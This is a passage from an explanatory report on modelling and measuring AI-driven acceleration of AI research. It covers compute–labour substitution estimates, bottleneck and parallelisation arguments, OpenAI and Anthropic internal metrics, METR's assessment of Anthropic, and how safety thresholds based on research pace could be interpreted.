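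Many studies report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Taxis and drivers on a single shift are perfect complements, since a firm with ten taxis gains nothing from an eleventh driver.

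The table shows what happens to research effort when a laboratory adds researchers but no compute, with γ at one half.

| Relationship | ρ | σ | Twice the researchers | 1,000 times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | Infinite | 1.5 | 500 | No limit |
| Substitutes | 0.61 | 2.58 | 1.47 | 330 | No limit |
| In between (Cobb–Douglas) | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 32 | No limit |
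| Mild complements | −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| Stronger complements | −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Strong complements | −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Perfect complements | Minus infinity | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When ρ is −1, for example, doubling the researchers gives (½ × 1 + ½ × ½)^(−1), or 1.33.

When staff doubles, most of the rows are nearly the same, and the results for ρ = 0 and ρ = −0.2 differ by about 1%. With a thousand times as many researchers, those two results differ by a factor of three. A company that has only doubled its staff relative to its compute therefore has almost no evidence about what a thousandfold increase would do.

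### Estimating σ from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research from the way companies responded to changing prices. If a company minimises its costs, the CES function implies that

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage/price of compute) + a constant

Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to labour. If σ is 1, the company uses twice as much compute per researcher, and compute's share of its spending stays the same. If σ is 2, it uses four times as much, so compute's share rises. If σ is 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much, so the share falls.

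The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year, though the periods listed add up to only 25. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems did none of the research in those years. They priced compute at the rental rates for the chips each company was probably using, such as A100s for OpenAI in 2022 and H100s in 2024.

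Research compute was harder to find, so they estimated it. They added up the training compute of each company's known models each year and divided by three, because The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 when the input is research compute, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But a researcher may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the company's best ones, and these tests take more compute as the models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version whose input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. In that version σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would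 mean perfect complements.

The answers differ because the price of a FLOP fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Suppose a FLOP becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models come to need a hundred times as much compute. An experiment of fixed size then costs a tenth as much, but one at the scale of the largest models costs ten times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If we treat that as buying FLOP, they spent more on something that was getting cheaper, as they would if compute could substitute for researchers. If we treat it as buying near-frontier experiments, they spent more on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

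Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with other selections of data and got these values of σ.

| Data | Input is compute | Input is near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout. This holds for the last column, but with different compute prices the other estimate of σ falls to 0.89, at which the inputs are no longer substitutes. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it can't rule out a σ of 1.

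The assumption about research compute is the weakest part of the study. It sets research compute outside final training runs at a third of the compute in those runs, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's was about nine times as much in 2024. The ratio has probably also changed over time, as it did at the Allen Institute for AI, where development's share of compute rose sharply between an earlier project and Olmo 3. This matters because only a constant error would be harmless, since it would change nothing but the constant in the equation. A fixed ratio also implies that every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

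Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The version based on compute has better data, but controlling for the size of the company's models changed the answer, which should not happen if that version is correct. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

An experiment could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure how much each team achieves. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI labour instead of people, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from either change alone but twice the progress from both together, researchers and compute would be strong complements.

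### Does scarce compute cap progress?

When ρ is negative, the CES function has a ceiling that no number of researchers can exceed. Some people therefore argue that AI systems could not speed up AI research much without more chips. Epoch AI made this argument using a σ of 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a maximum speed of about six times today's.

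In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson disputes this argument. Estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap AI software progress at 2 to 100 times its present rate. With a ρ of −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold. Progress would then slow again as good ideas became harder to find.

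Davidson thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. One of his reasons is that economists usually estimate ρ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while millions of AI researchers would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. The CES function is popular because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a range.

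Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce has too few machines, but over the years its managers can find ways to work with fewer machines per person. Davidson argues that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks.

These estimates also describe only the effect of adding workers, and the factory studies can't measure the effect of ability, which clearly matters in research. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one, though eight guesses are weak evidence for a particular number.

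Davidson also objects that researchers need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

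This answer is less convincing if Gundlach and colleagues are right that much of the measured progress came from innovations that work better at larger scale. In that case, larger training runs may have kept that progress going. Epoch AI describes such innovations as a compute bottleneck. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, considers it a key question in the dispute whether the main algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

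The CES function also treats compute and staff symmetrically, so with a ρ of −0.2, unlimited compute could make a fixed staff at most 32 times as productive. If a company starts with equal spending on both inputs, then increases its compute a million-fold and its staff a hundredfold, the function implies that it should now spend only 14% of its research budget on compute. AI companies spend well over half, which suggests that compute has not reached such a limit. This evidence against a limit is weaker if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has not grown in the same way.

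Davidson also reasons backwards from the maximum speed that unlimited help could allow. He talked to researchers about what they could do with such help, such as stopping failed experiments early and improving every part of the software, and he finds it implausible that the maximum is less than ten times today's speed. This rules out most of the economic estimates, but it relies on an intuition about the quantity in dispute.

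The ceiling also depends on γ, the weight on compute, which Davidson sets at one half. If the weight is two thirds, which is closer to compute's share of OpenAI's research spending, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to 7.6. Davidson's intuition about the maximum speed would then require a ρ above about −0.18.

Davidson concludes that compute bottlenecks probably won't matter much early on. He says that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but in the table above the results already differ by a factor of three when labour has grown 1,000-fold. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware.

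More researchers can also raise the limit on research output when human labour is the scarce input. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. The central estimate of the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. At the central estimate, if AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour makes research at most about six times as productive as people working alone. If AI can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370 times.

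*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. But Tadepalli's model doesn't settle the dispute over compute, because it doesn't include a shortage of compute for experiments.

### Combining the inputs into one index

Cunningham and colleagues suggest averaging the growth rates of the inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending, which gives forecasters a single index of research effort. They derive the weights by assuming that companies minimise their costs.

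A company might spend $200 million on research compute and $100 million on researchers. If an extra million dollars achieved more when spent on compute, the company would move money from salaries to chips until the advantage disappeared. The last dollar spent on either would then add the same amount of research. A 1% increase in compute costs $2 million and a 1% increase in researchers costs $1 million, so the extra compute must add twice as much research.

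If doubling both compute and researchers doubles research effort, increasing both by 1% raises it by 1%. Compute therefore contributes two thirds of that increase and researchers one third, the same as their shares of spending.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, so compute made up 59% of the two combined. Compute's share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff, but includes their equity and a broader set of research costs. Ho and Whitfill use 67%. Their growth rates give the following index for the period since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

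| Input | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 3.7-fold | 1.88 | 67% | 1.26 |
| Staff | 2.3-fold | 1.23 | 33% | 0.40 |
| Research effort | 3.2-fold | 1.66 | | 1.66 |

The exact weights hardly matter here, because both inputs grew fast. Research effort grows 3.1-fold a year if compute's share is 59%, and 3.3-fold if it is 75%. A larger problem is that the compute figure measures growth in spending. A dollar bought more compute each year, so the amount of compute grew faster than spending and the index is somewhat too low.

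The choice between an index and a headcount matters more when we compare effort with results. Ho and Whitfill assume that algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, which is 1.59 doublings. Efficiency therefore doubled 0.96 times for each doubling of the index, but 1.29 times for each doubling of staff. Tadepalli measures research input by headcount alone, so the same progress looks like a better return on research.

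We can also use an index to estimate what would happen if compute stopped growing. If the index's weights stayed the same, which requires an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, increasing staff 2.3-fold a year would raise research effort by only 32% a year. Ho and Whitfill calculate that fixed compute would cut the returns to adding researchers to a third. If compute and researchers are complements, the returns would shrink further as compute became scarcer relative to staff.

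*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that existing estimates of the returns to software research may include gains that were only possible with more compute, because the number of researchers and the amount of compute grew together in the past.

The weights are right only if companies spend efficiently. A company that can't find enough good researchers at the salaries it offers would gain more from another researcher than from spending the same money on chips, so researchers deserve more weight than their share of spending. Spending shares also give the wrong weights when a company orders too many chips because its rivals do. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the shares are still informative in such cases because they show what the company believes each input is worth. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ also depend on efficient spending.

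Another difficulty is that the shares can change quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Suppose, for illustration, that it rose from 0.1% to 10% of the research budget. A hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, which would add 0.007 doublings to research effort if weighted by the starting share and 0.66 if weighted by the final share. A forecaster would need to update the weights often, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on inference for research.

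### Work that has to happen in order

These formulas don't include elapsed time. 365 people working for one day count as one researcher-year, the same as one person working for a year, but they can't replace that person if each day's work depends on what happened the day before.

Suppose a project needs ten rounds of twelve experiments, and each experiment takes a week. The team needs the results of each round to design the next. With enough chips to run four experiments at a time, the project takes 30 weeks. Tripling the number of chips reduces this to ten weeks, but further chips don't help, and neither do more researchers. To finish sooner, the team must find a way to shorten the experiments or use fewer rounds.

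Faster researchers would save some time. If each of the project's ten rounds takes five days of computing and two days of studying the results, researchers who did their part instantly would shorten the project from 70 days to 50. The remaining 50 days depend on the speed of the chips and the length of the experiments. Ho and Whitfill say that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could not make infinite progress in five minutes.

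Researchers also cannot run every possible experiment at once. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a model with ten trillion parameters, each either 0 or 1. Such a model has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

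### Limits on working in parallel

Researchers who work at the same time may also duplicate one another's work. Two factories with the same design make twice as many cars, but two teams that discover the same algorithm have discovered only one algorithm. Economists usually account for this by raising research effort in the Jones equation to a power λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

dA/dt = δ F^λ A^φ

If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling it makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, and a hundredfold increase makes it ten times as fast. A λ below 1 also lowers any ceiling that scarce compute puts on the speed of progress. If scarce compute limits the increase in research effort to 32-fold, a λ of 0.5 limits the increase in speed to less than sixfold.

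Past growth rates alone don't determine λ, so a forecaster can't use them alone to predict the effect of a sudden arrival of AI researchers. In a field that grows steadily, the growth rate of technology equals λ/(1 − φ) times the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubles every year, a field with λ = 1 and φ = 0 doubles its technology every year, and so does a field with λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.5. But if both fields suddenly got ten times as many researchers, the first would immediately progress ten times as fast and the second only about three times as fast. Ho and Whitfill note that some earlier estimates put λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, and they consider this unrealistic.

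Trammell argues that a constant λ is still too optimistic, because it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Better tools, such as a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once, might shorten the process.

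He calls such tools parallelisation technology. In his model, the amount of useful research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the technology for using them together. If a company can coordinate at most 10,000 researchers and has 1,000, hiring another 1,000 helps. If AI then gives it a million researchers, they achieve no more than 10,000 would until someone finds a better way to organise them.

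What happens after AI takes over research depends on how quickly this limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the research inputs, the usual models still apply.
- If it rises more slowly than the inputs but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates without end, but more slowly than those models predict.
- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster but won't make it keep accelerating.

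AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than human ones. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records immediately, so the limit might rise sharply when they replace human staff. Trammell cites Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, as an example of parallelisation technology. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

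Trammell thinks that in the past, progress usually depended more on how many researchers there were than on how many could work together. If so, historical data contain little information about how many can usefully work together. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and a fixed period to work on it, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Because NanoGPT is small, this would be a better test of how well agents coordinate than of how long they would wait for experiments on the largest models.

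## What do the measures mean when AI does the research?

A company that uses AI agents for research can increase its research labour without hiring anyone. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing errors. The chips that run an agent count as compute, but the agent does the work of a researcher.

### How agents blur the inputs

Suppose a company uses 1,000 chips for research experiments, then switches 200 of them to running AI agents that do research. Its headcount and total research compute stay the same, but it now has more labour and a fifth less compute for experiments. A forecaster could see the change only if the company published separate figures for the compute used for experiments and for running agents.

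Even with those figures, converting chips into researchers requires knowing how good the agents are. Suppose one chip runs an agent that attempts a four-hour research task in an hour and succeeds half the time. Working day and night, it makes 168 attempts a week and completes 84 of them. That is 336 hours of human work, or about eight researchers' working weeks. If a better model succeeds three quarters of the time, the same chip does the work of more than twelve researchers. The company's AI labour then grows by half with no new chips or staff. Forecasters liked inputs because they could count them without judging what AI can do, but counting this kind of labour requires that judgement.

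When AI agents do research, more of it also gets done in a calendar year. If the total number of researcher-years grows by 11% a year, each year counts as about 2.5 trials in Davidson's forecast. If agents suddenly double the work done in a year, the total grows by 22% and that year should count as about 4.7 trials. Counting only human researchers would still give 2.5 trials, and counting calendar years would give one.

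One measure of how much agents help is "serial labor acceleration", which Redwood Research defines in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. An acceleration of four means that a company's AI systems are as valuable to it as having its technical staff work four times as fast without AI. Working four times as fast is worth more than having four times as many staff, because it also speeds up work that must be done in sequence. Anthropic had reported that its staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain from its model Mythos, but Redwood Research thought a serial acceleration of four very unlikely.

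### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI published two sets of measurements in the autumn of 2026. In September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

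A summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026), puts the labour of OpenAI's agents at 3.1 times human labour. Any such ratio depends on how one converts agents' work into human work. A ratio of spending on agents to spending on wages, for example, will fall when models get cheaper to run, even if the agents do as much work as before.

The second set, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), has three groups of measures. The inputs include how much staff use agents, how that usage compares with labour costs, and how researchers divide their time. The process measures cover research activity and researchers' opinions of AI. The outputs are lines of code changed, experiments run, and scores on OpenAI's own version of the ECI. Only the ECI is an output in the sense that matters for AGI, because experiments use compute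 and may find nothing, and more code doesn't necessarily make a better model.

The agents' abilities are very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs trained models. A company that mostly needs its training runs checked would therefore get much more labour from the same agents than one that needs inference code.

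The 46% is surprisingly low compared with METR's time horizons, which give recent models a success rate of around 50% on tasks that take a person a working week. OpenAI and METR may judge success differently, but the gap suggests that everyday research is harder for agents than test tasks of the same length.

Udinmwen also reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of agent compute a day. A researcher who costs $1 million a year, the figure assumed earlier, costs about $4,000 per working day. Dividing research spending by wages would count that researcher and $23,000 of agent compute as nearly seven effective researchers. This number reflects what the company pays for the agents' work, which may be more or less than the work is worth.

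OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these measures do, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People there still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic tried to measure the agents' contribution more directly. One of the three measures it proposed in September 2026 was the share of its AI research done by AI. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the result.

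The share of research that AI leads differs from the amount by which AI speeds research up. If Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and staff did as much work as they would have without AI, the total would be 35% larger than without AI. But people also work faster with AI on projects they lead themselves, which the 26% leaves out. On the other hand, the projects that Claude leads may be less important than average. They probably also use less compute, since research driven by AI took only about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in the week for which the company published figures.

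Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of the year. The trend is in a percentage, so it has to level off before 100%. The tasks that AI takes over last may also be the hardest.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

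On 5 November 2026, METR published the most thorough outside study of whether AI has sped up a company's research. METR's staff spent a little over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, working with Anthropic's data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time and included interviews with about fifteen Anthropic staff.

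METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, headcounts, staff surveys and records of AI use. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

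Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, so Anthropic made almost two years of its earlier progress in one. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

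The range is wide partly because the index has no natural unit, so an analyst can stretch the upper part of the scale, which makes recent progress look faster.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. When METR included models from all developers, it fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz. Someone looking only at released models could still argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in the trend.

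Progress at Anthropic was also fairly slow before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong by a pseudonymous writer, develops this objection. Each company has sped up once. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's doubled in speed in late 2025 and has been roughly steady since. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, so nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's may have had the same cause as OpenAI's, a year later.

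The public scores can't rule out this serious alternative. If it is right, the acceleration came from a new training method that companies can adopt only once, and there is little reason to expect another acceleration like it. METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But it judged that by October 2026, AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

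Readers can't check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered, but it acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

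### Was it AI or more research compute?

METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

A larger training run can improve a model even if researchers have learned nothing new. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had the figures and is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute does not explain the acceleration. Research compute could still have grown faster, because a company can increase the size of its final training runs at the usual rate while running many more experiments.

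Tadepalli, who expects a company to give more productive researchers more compute, divides the credit with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

speed of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour then accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. If we apply this split to METR's 80%, AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration, research compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%.

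The result depends on the assumption that research compute grew in proportion to AI's help. Chips are scarce, and a company that wants more for research may have to take them from customers. If AI doubled the labour but Anthropic raised research compute by only a quarter in response, AI's share would be 63%. Under the Jones equation, steady growth in inputs leads to steady progress, so research compute must also have grown faster than before to explain an acceleration. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to publish its research compute before and after October 2025.

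METR and Tadepalli may also define "cause" differently. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had made experiments easier to run, then without AI it would have had neither the agents nor the extra chips, and we could credit AI with both gains. But if we ask how fast Anthropic would progress with its present AI and its old research compute, we should credit the extra chips separately. That question matters more to a regulator, and Tadepalli concludes that his result supports rules that restrict research compute.

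### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into shared projects as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worked out what this implies for research.

His simplest model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If β is the share of time they spent coding and M is the increase in code, their total output rises by

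M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The exponent is there because eight times as much code is less than eight times as useful when researchers have no more time to think about results.

The answer barely depends on how easily coding can replace other research work. The table expresses this ease as σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work.

| σ | Speed-up while coding | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in research output |
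|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

If coding and other work are complements, researchers stop coding once they have enough code and spend the remaining time on other work. They could then have produced eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time. If the two are substitutes, researchers code nearly all day, so a smaller speed-up would produce the same amount of code. The results are so close partly by luck, because the effect of σ almost cancels out when M is near 7.4. Data on how researchers spend their time, which OpenAI has begun to collect, would help determine which row is right.

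A bigger problem is that a line of code may be worth less than it used to be. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If AI makes code 1.83 times as long, the true increase is about 4.4-fold. When Kwa also assumes that AI helps less with the most important code, the estimated increase in research output falls to between 1.8-fold and 2.1-fold.

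AI also makes it easy to write programs that nobody would have bothered with before, such as a web page for watching an agent work. If AI code is 1.5 times as long, and half of what remains after adjusting for length is nearly worthless, the useful increase is only 2.7-fold and research output rises by a factor of 1.6. But AI surely helps with some work besides coding. If it speeds that up by 30%, Kwa's simple estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22. His central estimate is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree with it.

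Progress speeds up by less than researchers' output rises, because experiments also need compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, if research compute stays fixed, a 2.83-fold rise in output per researcher speeds up research by a factor of 1.77. The estimated gain gets smaller at each step from code to better models.

| What is measured at Anthropic | Increase | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster staff say they work with the best internal model, October 2026 | 12-fold | Brinsa |
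| Code merged per contributor, second quarter of 2026 | 8-fold | Kwa |
| Output as estimated by staff, March 2026 | 4-fold | Kwa |
| Output per researcher from coding agents | 2.5-fold | Kwa |
| Speed at which AECI scores rise | 1.9-fold | Brinsa |

The first figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In the same early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff do now, however. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, technical workers reported a median 3x gain in speed but only a 1.4x to 2x gain in the value of their work.

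### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

Progress at Anthropic sped up while the company was also adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if those inputs stopped growing. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep progress speeding up without any growth in human labour or training compute.

Their model adds a feedback loop to the Jones equation. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find further improvements in algorithms. Progress keeps speeding up if

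φ + a × b > 1

Here φ is the effect of past discoveries on new ones, as in the Jones equation. Ability rises by a% when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, and research speeds up by b% when ability rises by 1%. If φ is 0.5, a × b has to be above 0.5. Below that, each improvement still helps to find the next one, but the growth rate falls over time.

Full automation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for progress to accelerate. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. In this model, there would be no explosion if the difficulty of finding good ideas grew faster than the machines' abilities. An acceleration can begin while people still do part of the work, and it can end when an input such as data or experimental compute becomes scarce.

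Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the ECI. They calculate that an acceleration sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents launched. Over ten points, 15% per point compounds to a fourfold gain and 9% to a 2.4-fold gain.

We can roughly convert these figures into the equation's terms. In the Llama families, doubling training compute added 2.5 to 3 points on the current ECI scale, so one point corresponds to about 30% more effective compute. A 15% gain from 30% more effective compute means that a × b is a little over 0.5, which fits a φ of just under 0.5. With the φ of about 0.8 that Jones found for Moore's law, the required gain would be only 5% per point, which the estimated 9% already exceeds. With a φ of 0, the required gain would be 30%. The conclusion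 that AI has not reached the threshold therefore depends heavily on φ, which nobody has measured well.

The 9% is no more reliable, since it comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. If the engineers overestimate that help, as the developers in METR's trial did, the true figure is lower. But Cunningham and colleagues find that the return has been rising recently, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

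They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones, since AI systems might keep getting better at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving as fast at other economically valuable work. METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same limitation because it covers well-specified tasks. Such an acceleration could be self-sustaining while progress toward AGI is still slower than the index suggests.

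### Safety thresholds measured in time

AI companies have begun to use the pace of progress in their safety rules, partly because a threshold set at full automation would be triggered too late. In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk from automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not the argument, partly because Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

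Anthropic's criterion is a "sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the overall pace of its progress. In its April 2026 document on Mythos Preview, the company said it was well short of that. The criterion measures output per unit of time, so Anthropic can apply it without converting agents into an equivalent number of human researchers. It still needs a baseline, a measure of progress and a way to separate AI's contribution from everything else.

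By August, Anthropic was much closer to the threshold. According to Brinsa, its public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two. It described this estimate as more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

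METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's stronger view that, judging by METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

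Much of this dispute is about how much of the acceleration AI causes. If AI causes only part of it, the total has to more than double before AI's part reaches a factor of two. The table divides the acceleration between AI and other causes on a logarithmic scale.

| AI's share of the acceleration | AI's part if progress is 1.9 times as fast | AI's part if progress is 3 times as fast | Total needed for AI's part to reach 2 |
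|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% (METR) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 44% (Tadepalli's split) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

With METR's central figures, Anthropic has not reached a doubling caused by AI, but it has if the true acceleration is near the top of METR's range. With Tadepalli's split, it is well short even then. A company that interprets the criterion as Tadepalli does could therefore progress more than four times as fast as before without crossing its threshold.

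Kwa argues that because extra compute doesn't count towards the doubling, researchers' output would have to rise about 3.5-fold to reach it, which he thinks essentially requires AI to do over 90% of the coding. If Anthropic's research compute also grew eightfold in the meantime, its research would be about five times as fast by the time AI alone accounted for a doubling.

A sustained doubling also takes time to confirm. METR's estimate compares scores before October 2025 with those from the year that followed. During a year of measurement, a company moving at twice the old pace makes what used to be two years of progress, so safeguards triggered by the result would take effect only after that progress.

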